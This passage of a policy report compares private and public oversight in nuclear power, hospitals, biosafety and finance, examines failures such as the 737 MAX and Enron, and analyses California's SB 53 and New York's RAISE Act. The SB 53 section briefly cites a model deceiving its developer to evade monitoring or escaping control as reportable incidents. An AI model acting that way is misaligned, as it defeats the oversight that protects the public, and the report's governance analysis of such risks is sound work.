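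In *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (2019), the surgeon Carlos Pellegrini objected that the researchers had measured the wrong things and argued that studies should look at the outcomes accreditation is meant to improve. He also cited a count of 170 published analyses, of which 79% favoured accreditation or certification and 2% were negative. His first point is fair, because a standard on preventing infections may have little effect on deaths from heart failure. The count is less persuasive, because studies with favourable results are more likely to be published, and many such studies measure whether hospitals follow recommended procedures, which is easier to change than whether patients survive.

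One study suggests that inspection itself briefly reduces patient deaths. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during the week of a Joint Commission survey with those admitted in the three weeks before or after. About 7.0% of the first group died within 30 days, compared with 7.2% of the second. The gap is small, but differences in hospital size or wealth are less likely to explain it because the study compared patients within the same hospitals. Staff may be more careful when an inspector might be watching. If so, hospitals perform slightly better during a survey than they normally do, and an AI auditor who visits once a year could get a similarly flattering picture of a developer's controls.

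### Biology

Genetic engineering is unusual because the scientists themselves asked for restrictions. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a voluntary pause on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume the work. They agreed to match each experiment's containment to its estimated risk and to put off the most dangerous experiments.

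A meeting of scientists couldn't enforce this. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned the idea into its Guidelines in 1976 and made following them a condition of its grants. NIH relaxed many of the rules over the next few years, as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated. It still writes the Guidelines and asks for public comment on changes. For example, after publishing a proposal in August 2023, NIH (2024) amended the Guidelines to cover gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a population.

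Local committees do most of the checking. An institution covered by the Guidelines must have an institutional biosafety committee, which reviews planned experiments and their containment. The committee must have at least five members, at least two of whom have no other connection to the institution. The rest are mostly employees, who know the laboratories well but may be reluctant to obstruct a colleague's work. Institutions must also report serious accidents and violations to NIH.

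If an institution breaks the NIH Guidelines, NIH can suspend or end its funding for recombinant research, or require NIH approval before further projects begin. NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* applies the Guidelines to all such research at any organisation that receives NIH support for it. A university with one relevant grant must therefore follow them even in projects that a company or charity pays for. A government could attach a similar condition to AI contracts, requiring a developer that sells one model to a ministry to meet the standard for all its frontier models.

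Funding conditions don't cover privately funded work. A company that takes no NIH money for recombinant research has no duty to NIH to follow the Guidelines. Some companies follow them anyway, and NIH (2026) notes that other federal departments have adopted them. Local law can cover some of the remaining research. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, made the Guidelines binding on all recombinant research in the city, whoever funded it. But a company can usually choose a different city. The gap would probably be larger in AI, because the leading developers get most of their money from investors and customers, whereas academic biology depends heavily on public grants.

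Little direct evidence shows that the Guidelines have prevented accidents, although their long use and wide adoption show that researchers can work under them. For decades outsiders could see little of the committees' work unless they asked for the minutes. NIH now requires institutions to post the approved minutes of meetings held from June 2025 onwards, a change that the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) announced to its researchers. This may eventually allow comparisons between committees, though minutes record a committee's decisions and not whether laboratories followed them.

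The rules may soon change a great deal. NIH began a review in September 2025 and released a draft policy on 19 August 2026, with comments open until 19 October. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, the final policy will replace the Guidelines, which remain in force until then. CITI Program, which provides research-ethics training, explains that the draft would extend oversight to biohazards that don't involve genetic engineering and reduce paperwork for some low-risk research. Regulating by hazard makes more sense than regulating by technique, since a dangerous natural virus can escape as easily as an engineered one. However, covering more hazards would not by itself extend oversight to companies that don't need NIH's money.

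### Finance

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) comes closest to a full private regulator. It writes rules for US brokerage firms, inspects the firms and punishes violations. Congress allowed associations of this kind in 1938, four years after creating the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to regulate the markets. FINRA dates from 2007, when the brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Most brokerages that deal with the public must by law be members, so membership works as a licence, and a firm that FINRA expels can no longer do that business.

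FINRA's staff draft a rule with advice from committees that include people from the industry. The board must authorise the proposal before FINRA files it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. FINRA also puts many proposals out for comment before filing them and often changes them in response (FINRA, 2026). Most major changes can't take effect until the SEC approves them, and the SEC can amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

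A minor rule on gifts shows how finance divides the work. Brokers could give a client's employee gifts worth up to $100 a year, a limit meant to prevent bribery. FINRA proposed raising it to $300, and the SEC agreed in February 2026 (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Congress didn't have to consider the change, but a public agency still had to approve it.

FINRA examines firms according to how risky it thinks they are. If it finds a violation, it can fine the firm, suspend a broker or bar them from the industry. A firm that contests the charge gets a hearing before a FINRA panel and can then appeal to a second FINRA body, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. Most cases settle long before that. The appeals protect firms against unfair punishment, but they do less for investors, because nobody appeals when FINRA fails to bring a case.

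Members pay for FINRA through fees, and its board has more governors from outside the industry than from inside it. The fees save taxpayers money and give FINRA a steadier budget than an agency that depends on Congress. But FINRA might go easy on the firms that fund it, or fine them heavily to raise money. To limit the second risk, FINRA spends fines only on specific purposes, such as investor education, and only with the board's approval (FINRA 2026). According to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, FINRA invested $27.7 million in 2025 in better tools for examinations, investigations and discipline. It has also been giving members rebates on their fees, which FINRA (2026) describes as consistent with its not-for-profit status, though investors might prefer that it hire more examiners.

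FINRA's disciplinary caseload is falling, which critics can cite as evidence that it is too soft. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 the year before, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). The article connects the drop to the Trump administration's retreat from regulation, but cases had been falling for about a decade. Better behaviour, fewer firms or weaker enforcement could each explain part of the decline, and the count alone is not enough to distinguish between them.

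Data on individual brokers are more informative. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public records and found that about 7% of US financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after misconduct, but many soon found work at another firm. FINRA's disclosure rules made the study possible, which is a strength of the system, but the findings also show that publishing a broker's record often isn't enough to keep a repeat offender out of the industry.

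Brokerages have the opposite complaint, that FINRA acts as lawmaker, prosecutor and judge without the safeguards that bind a government agency. For instance, the federal freedom of information law doesn't cover FINRA, and some firms argue that its powers are unconstitutional. FINRA announced that its board heard about an outside review of its enforcement programme in June 2026, shortly before the review was published, at a meeting where the SEC's chairman also spoke. The SEC can therefore press FINRA informally as well as by rejecting its rules. That makes FINRA more accountable, but it also allows a change of president to quickly affect how strict a supposedly independent body is.

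### What the four have in common

| Field | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Public lever | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | NRC sets the legal minimum; INPO sets higher objectives | NRC inspectors and INPO's peer reviewers | Operating licence | Plants run far more reliably than in 1980, but INPO's share of the credit is unclear |
| Hospitals | CMS sets conditions; accreditors add detail | Private accreditors, with state inspectors checking a sample | Medicare payments | Patients do about as well as at state-reviewed hospitals |
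| Biology | NIH, building on scientists' proposals | Local biosafety committees | Research funding | Long use and wide adoption, but little data on accidents |
| Finance | FINRA, with SEC approval | FINRA's examiners, under SEC oversight | Compulsory membership and SEC powers | Useful public records, but many repeat offenders |

In each field, organisations need either permission to operate or money from the state, so they have a reason to cooperate with private reviewers or local committees even when they dislike the findings. That incentive is strongest when they can't operate without what the state provides, as with a utility that needs a licence to run a reactor. It is weaker for a biotechnology company, which can do without an NIH grant.

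The public authority also has its own ways of getting information. The NRC has inspectors at every plant, CMS sends state inspectors to accredited hospitals, the SEC can examine brokerages directly, and NIH receives accident reports. NIH's arrangement is the weakest because it relies mostly on institutions to report their own failures.

People who do the work have a large say in the standards in all four fields, but in hospitals, biology and finance a public body either issues the basic text or has to approve it. In nuclear power, INPO can write its own objectives with little danger to the public, because plants must still meet the NRC's legal requirements even if an objective is weak. The White House accord has no similar legal requirements behind it.

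These fields have also had decades to learn from routine operation. An INPO team can compare a reactor with its own record from two years earlier, and Medicare has data on millions of patients. Frontier developers replace their models within months, so an evaluator may have little history to compare a new one with. An AI institute modelled on INPO could still review how a company manages its tests and who can delay a release, because those arrangements usually outlast any single model. But a US developer needs no federal licence to release a model, so if its managers ignored the institute's findings, as Philadelphia Electric's did, no regulator could force a shutdown by suspending a federal licence.

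## How has divided control failed in other industries?

A public authority that can withhold permission has to know when to do so. No US airline could have flown the Boeing 737 MAX without approval from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The agency approved the plane in March 2017 without fully understanding software that later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Controls on breast implants, company accounts and mortgage bonds failed in related ways, and in each case the state relied on a private organisation to check the company.

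### The Boeing 737 MAX

An aircraft design needs a type certificate from the FAA, which confirms that it meets federal safety rules. The FAA writes the rules and grants the certificate, but Congress lets it delegate much of the checking. Since 2005 it has done this through Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which a unit inside the manufacturer tests and approves parts of the design on the agency's behalf. Boeing employs the members of its unit, although they represent the FAA in that role.

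The FAA intended to delegate routine matters and keep anything new or critical to safety for its own engineers. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing's unit, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

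The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a pilot's command by moving a surface on the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor, although the plane had two. In the original design, it could move the tail surface by up to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software activate at lower speeds.

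The FAA's engineers never got a full picture of MCAS. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will react within four seconds. Boeing mentioned the test repeatedly in internal documents but never told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to. In 2013 a group of employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, since calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee who represented the FAA approved the plan.

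On 30 March 2016, Boeing managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS. About three hours later, a Boeing pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who didn't know about the redesign, agreed. The House committee couldn't establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it either. The FAA had at first kept the authority to approve two safety analyses covering MCAS, but it delegated both approvals to Boeing's unit in the last months before certification.

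On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a faulty sensor also triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and the crash killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

Boeing told the committee that it hadn't hidden MCAS and that its employees had repeatedly mentioned the software to regulators and described it as new. The committee's staff accepted that Boeing had disclosed the system but objected to how. In a January 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that sets training requirements. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

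An audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The process was therefore inadequate, and following it more strictly would not have fixed the problem.

Of the four tasks, checking failed first. Boeing's representatives raised some concerns inside the company, including one about the single sensor, but didn't pass them to the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure. Permission failed next because the FAA granted it based on an incomplete account of the design. The written rules also had gaps. They didn't require Boeing to share the simulator result, and they gave too little guidance on adding new technology to an old model.

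Punishment was weak too. In 2015 Boeing paid $12 million to settle earlier cases in which the FAA had found that people who were supposed to represent the agency were promoting Boeing's interests. The company's gross profits over the previous five years or so exceeded $80 billion. Some FAA managers also overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, for instance on protecting the MAX's rudder cables, so better information alone might not have been enough.

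Aviation's strong safety record offers limited support for delegation. The FAA had delegated work to industry for more than 50 years, as aviation authorities elsewhere do, and from 2010 to 2018 only one passenger died in an accident on a US airline. However, that figure leaves out the system's worst failure, the two MAX crashes, because both involved foreign airlines. The record also comes mostly from designs with years of service, so it is weaker evidence about how delegated checkers handle new features, which are usually what most needs checking in frontier AI.

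Delegation also has a practical defence, because the FAA could never repeat all of Boeing's work. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a blog post in favour of delegation, puts the FAA's certification engineers at about 400 and Boeing's engineers at 40,000 or more. But to catch this problem, the FAA only needed to have its own experts review the system that could override the pilots, and to require Boeing to report changes to it.

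### Boeing's powers since the crashes

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers now have to disclose safety-critical information, including how a system that acts without a pilot's command could fail. The FAA approves individual members of the ODA units, and it must review a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots' reactions before delegating approval of a critical design feature. The Act also bars a manufacturer's supervisors from interfering with the unit's work.

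These rules closely match the failures, but they haven't removed the pressure on unit members. An expert panel that the Act created reported in 2024 that Boeing's managers had less scope to retaliate against unit members than before, but could still influence their pay and their risk of being laid off. The FAA also found that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pushed a member to approve a 737 MAX in time for delivery, after the member had concluded that it didn't meet the standards.

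Boeing paid $3.1 million in January 2026 for that and hundreds of quality violations, some connected to an accident two years earlier, when a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines plane in flight. Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026) reports that this was the largest fine the law allowed, and that Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed such fines as a cost of doing business. The FAA also limited Boeing to 38 new planes a month until October 2025, which probably hurt the company much more than the fine.

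The FAA never withdrew all of Boeing's delegated powers. It took back the power to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each finished plane is safe to operate, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. According to View from the Wing, officials tried to return this power to Boeing in 2023, but the inspector general found that they had no objective criteria for doing so and had relied on three inspections for the 787.

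The next attempt was more careful. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks. After eight months, the FAA found that production quality looked comparable whoever issued the certificates, and it announced that Boeing would issue them for all 737 MAX and 787 planes from 20 July (FAA, 2026). This was a sensible way to test a delegate, and a regulator could similarly compare an AI developer's own evaluations with independent ones. But Boeing knew about the comparison, so its inspectors may have been more careful than usual, as hospital staff seem to be when surveyors visit.

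The FAA still decides whether a new design may fly, and it granted the type certificate for the smaller 737-7 in August (Boeing, 2026). But a company can influence even the agency's own tests. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could return to service. The inspector general is now examining the FAA's oversight of Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to the trade site airliners.de (*US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*).

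### PIP breast implants

The EU gives private certifiers a larger role in medical devices than the FAA gives Boeing. These companies check high-risk devices and, in effect, permit their sale. The manufacturer chooses and pays a "notified body", a certifier that a national government has approved. If the certifier is satisfied, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on its product and sell it throughout the EU.

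From 1997 the German certifier TÜV Rheinland assessed Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP's paperwork described an approved medical silicone, but for years the company filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel. French inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then, roughly 300,000 women worldwide had the implants. A British expert review led by Bruce Keogh found in 2012 that PIP implants were about two to six times as likely to rupture or leak as other brands, although it found no evidence of a long-term threat to health.

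TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, according to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). It announced every visit, and it never examined the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud by showing which silicone PIP was buying. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide evidence from TÜV.

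TÜV argued that PIP had deceived it too, and that the law required it to assess a quality system, not to investigate a crime. The court partly agreed. It held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but must take all necessary steps if it sees evidence that a device may not comply. The court left liability to national law, and Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year.

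Other claimants did better. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same German court accepted in principle that a notified body could owe damages for failing in its duties. In 2018 France's highest court overturned a ruling in TÜV's favour, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent. Victims had a strong reason to pursue TÜV, because PIP was in liquidation and could not compensate them.

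The checks failed because TÜV compared PIP's work with PIP's own documents. The technical standard was not at fault, since the industrial gel had never been approved. The US Food and Drug Administration inspected the factory in 2000 and then warned PIP about serious manufacturing faults in a different type of implant, but PIP kept its European certificate.

In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every three years. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices made these visits a legal duty and required tests of samples, but it set the minimum at one visit every five years. A determined fraud could still last for years between visits. An audit of an AI developer would have the same weakness if the auditor saw only the documents and models that the company had prepared for the audit.

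### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Publicly traded American companies must publish accounts checked by an independent auditor. Before 2002, the accounting profession wrote the auditing standards and largely policed the auditors, while the SEC had legal powers but seldom used them to examine auditors' work.

Enron, an energy trading company, used partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Under the rules of the time, it could leave out a partnership if independent investors controlled it and had put up at least 3% of its capital. One, Chewco, failed this test because Enron had supplied cash to back some of the supposedly outside money. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, accepted the accounts anyway. In November 2001 Enron corrected its results back to 1997, removing nearly $600 million of profit, and it went bankrupt the next month.

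Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. The Powers report (2002), an investigation for Enron's board, found that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and a related group of partnerships, so it was auditing deals it had helped to shape. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's internal experts, objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off its Enron work.

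The case against consulting fees is not conclusive. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that Enron had concealed the side agreement behind Chewco. A wider study by DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that auditors who earned more from a client's non-audit services were no less willing to warn that the client might fail. The Enron case alone can't show how often such fees corrupt an audit, but they gave Andersen a lot to lose by refusing to approve Enron's accounts.

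The profession tried to deal with bad auditing through peer review, in which another accounting firm examined an auditor's methods every three years. Deloitte & Touche gave Andersen a favourable review shortly after Enron collapsed, without having looked at Andersen's audit of Enron. Nuclear plants have federal inspectors as well as peer review, but auditors had no comparable public inspection. Senate investigators also reported in 2002 that SEC staff had not reviewed any of Enron's annual reports after the one for 1997.

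The main failure was poor checking by both the auditor and its reviewers. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and disciplines them under SEC supervision. The Act also restricted the consulting that audit firms can do for companies they audit.

The punishment of Andersen caused different problems. A jury convicted the firm in June 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and it stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then the firm had almost disappeared. Its collapse left four global audit firms, which will make an authority more reluctant to close another.

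### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1975 the SEC began using ratings from agencies it recognised to decide how much capital brokerage firms needed, and other regulators used them to limit what banks, pension funds and money-market funds could hold. A high rating therefore worked as a kind of permission, because many investors could not buy a bond without one.

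Credit rating agencies wrote the rating methods, applied them and collected their fees from the issuers of the bonds. The main agencies rated Enron a safe investment until four days before its bankruptcy. Despite that warning, Congress did not give the SEC power to register and inspect the agencies until 2006, and the same law barred the SEC from regulating how they reached their ratings.

In the years before the financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into bonds and paid agencies to rate them. Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), which Congress set up to investigate the crisis. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. The agencies had no legal duty to verify the information about the underlying loans, and SEC examiners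 found in 2008 that the agencies had not done so.

The agencies argued that their ratings were opinions, and that hardly anyone had expected house prices to fall across the whole country. This is a partial defence. Banks, investors and regulators made the same mistake, often with their own money at stake, so the agencies' fees can't fully explain it.

There is good evidence, however, that the fees mattered. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but S&P continued to charge investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie, in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid it, but the gap disappeared once S&P began charging issuers. The rise in S&P's ratings was in bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where an agency had more reason to please the issuer.

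Public authorities had left three of the four tasks to the rating agencies, and punishment came late. S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle government claims over its ratings. In 2010 Congress told federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules, which reduced the damage a bad rating could do without trying to make every rating accurate.

### How the failures happened

| Mechanism | 737 MAX | PIP | Enron | Credit ratings |
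|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | Test results and a redesign didn't reach the right FAA staff | Staff concealed the industrial gel | Enron concealed a side agreement | Agencies didn't verify loan data |
| Payment by the party checked | Boeing employed the FAA's representatives | PIP paid TÜV | Enron paid for audits and consulting | Issuers paid the agencies |
| Too little expertise in the public body | FAA handed over most certification tasks | Governments relied on the certifier | SEC left auditing to the profession | SEC couldn't regulate rating methods |
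| Public rules resting on unverified private judgments | Type certificate | CE mark | Audited accounts | Capital and investment rules |

The remedy for hidden information depends on why it is hidden. A legal duty to disclose might have led Boeing to give the FAA its simulator result, but it would have done little about PIP, which was already lying. Catching PIP required surprise visits, laboratory tests or a check of its invoices. An AI authority would probably need both a rule that developers report bad test results and its own access to their models and records.

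Organisations often pay the people who check them, even where the checks work reasonably well, as in American hospitals, so this arrangement can't be enough by itself to cause failure. It seems most dangerous when the client is large and the judgment is debatable. Both conditions apply when an auditor decides whether a frontier developer's controls are "robust".

The loss of expertise can compound, because each task an authority delegates gives its own engineers less practice. They then find it harder to judge the next request to delegate and harder to take the work back later. More staff would help, but even with hundreds more engineers, the FAA could still have missed the MCAS redesign if nobody had told them about it.

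When public rules rely on a private judgment, one mistake can affect everyone who depends on it. Patients, investors and airlines had little reason to repeat a check that the law treated as done. The Ohio proposal to presume that a verified AI developer took reasonable care could similarly lead courts and customers to stop asking what the verifier had tested. A government can limit this risk by letting new evidence quickly override the certificate and by repeating a sample of the private checks itself.

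## How do US state laws bind developers to their own safety frameworks?

California and New York require the largest developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers write their own rules, but the state attorney general can sue a developer that breaks them. Neither state licenses frontier models or writes technical standards for them.

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon produced their own. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state at what point a model's risks would become intolerable and how the company would keep them below that point. Each company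 also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that point.

Each company chose its own thresholds, and no government could act against a company that missed the deadline or later changed its mind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published a framework.

### California's SB 53

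California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

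The law deals only with catastrophic risk and leaves harm to individual chatbot users to other laws. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

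A large developer's framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models internally. It must also describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. The requirement to describe an approach to outside evaluation is weak, because a developer could probably meet it by explaining that it seldom uses outside evaluators.

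The developer must review the framework every year and can rewrite it at any time. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of making a material change. The justification does not need official approval, and the wording seems to let a company work under the new version for up to 30 days before publishing it.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It also sends assessments of internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and these stay confidential. An analysis for the California Legislature lists this confidentiality among the late changes to the bill.

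Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident is fairly narrow. It includes, for example, a loss of control that injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model hacking another company might not qualify if nobody was hurt.

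SB 53 also protects employees whose job includes managing the risk of such incidents. They can report a serious danger or a breach of the law to their managers, the attorney general or a federal authority, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that a report contributed to retaliation, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Legislators removed contractors from these protections late in the process. This was probably a mistake, since the engineers who reported the sleeping operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant worked for an outside company.

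The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, down from $10 million in the original bill. For the smallest company the law classes as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents and publish basic information about their models, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by the California State Assembly, would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the signed law doesn't require them.

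One clause of California's law lets developers follow federal rules instead of state ones for incident reporting, though they must still publish and follow a safety framework. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict as California's reporting rules. A developer that chooses to follow the designated document breaks California law if it fails to comply. Since guidance qualifies, California could make a voluntary federal reporting standard enforceable against any developer that opts in.

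### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, which would have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of SB 53 almost word for word.

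| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main companies covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten matters | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten |
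| Material changes | New text and justification within 30 days | The same |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Specific protection for safety staff | No specific section |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | A filing at least every two years and a share of the office's costs |
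| Public bodies | Office of Emergency Services takes reports; attorney general sues | New financial services office takes reports and makes rules; attorney general sues |
| Federal stand-in | Incident reporting only | The same, with copies of reports to the state |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls some of New York's remaining provisions "a marked departure". The registration rule comes closest to a licence, because no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current filing. But the filing mostly requires names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the Act gives the office no express power to refuse it because a model is dangerous.

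The office's power to make rules may matter more. The office can consider extra reporting and publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. For example, it might ask all developers to present test results in a common format so that outsiders could compare them.

### The limit of holding a company to its word

Both states can punish a developer that omits a required topic, makes misleading claims about its safety work or breaks its own framework, but neither law sets a minimum level of safety. For example, if a framework let a senior manager approve the release of a model that gave substantial help with biological weapons, and the manager approved it, the attorney general would have no obvious case under either law.

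In Ayres and Braithwaite's model of enforced self-regulation, firms also write their own rules, but a public agency can send weak ones back. The state laws make developers' rules enforceable without requiring an agency to approve them.

These laws also make precise promises riskier for the company. A developer that promises to repeat its tests every month breaks the law if it skips one, but a violation is much harder to show if it promised only to test "as appropriate". In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments that it had committed to publish, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The accusation was possible only because OpenAI had made a specific commitment, so a cautious company lawyer might conclude that it is safer to promise less.

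Legislators have tried to set a minimum standard for developers' precautions. The first version of New York's law included a ban on unreasonable risk, as did SB 1047, a similar California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Under these provisions, a court could have found a developer's precautions inadequate even if the company had fully followed its own framework. Hochul's objection has some force, because there is no agreed way to measure how likely a model is to cause a disaster. But courts regularly apply general standards such as "reasonable care" to unfamiliar products, so vagueness alone doesn't seem a sufficient reason to have no minimum.

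### What the frameworks promise

How much this matters depends on how much developers have promised. Stelling and her colleagues, who worked at SaferAI, an organisation that promotes AI risk management, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and sorted them into four groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk reduction and governance of the whole process.

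Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score achieved on each criterion would reach 54%, so most developers could improve a lot by copying their competitors. The gap was widest in governance, where a company using the best available practices would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

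Some of the weaknesses in these frameworks would make a state law hard to enforce. Stelling and colleagues point out that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often didn't make clear who had the final decision. All of the companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and an attorney general can't easily show that a company exceeded a limit it never stated.

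The scores only measure what companies have written down, though, and a company may do more or less than that. The researchers looked more at whether a commitment existed than at how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgment. Their benchmark also came from an earlier paper whose lead author worked on this study, and another group might have weighted the criteria differently. They published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check them. The comparisons between companies are probably more informative than the percentages, since a score of 34% doesn't mean a company is a third of the way to being safe.

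The study came out before SB 53 took effect. Repeating it would help show whether legal liability has made frameworks more specific or more evasive.

### Anthropic's new scaling policy

In February 2026 Anthropic, the highest-scoring company, withdrew one of the main promises in its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy had sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on those for biology laboratories, and each higher level required stronger security and safeguards. If a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic had promised to pause its training or hold back its release until they were.

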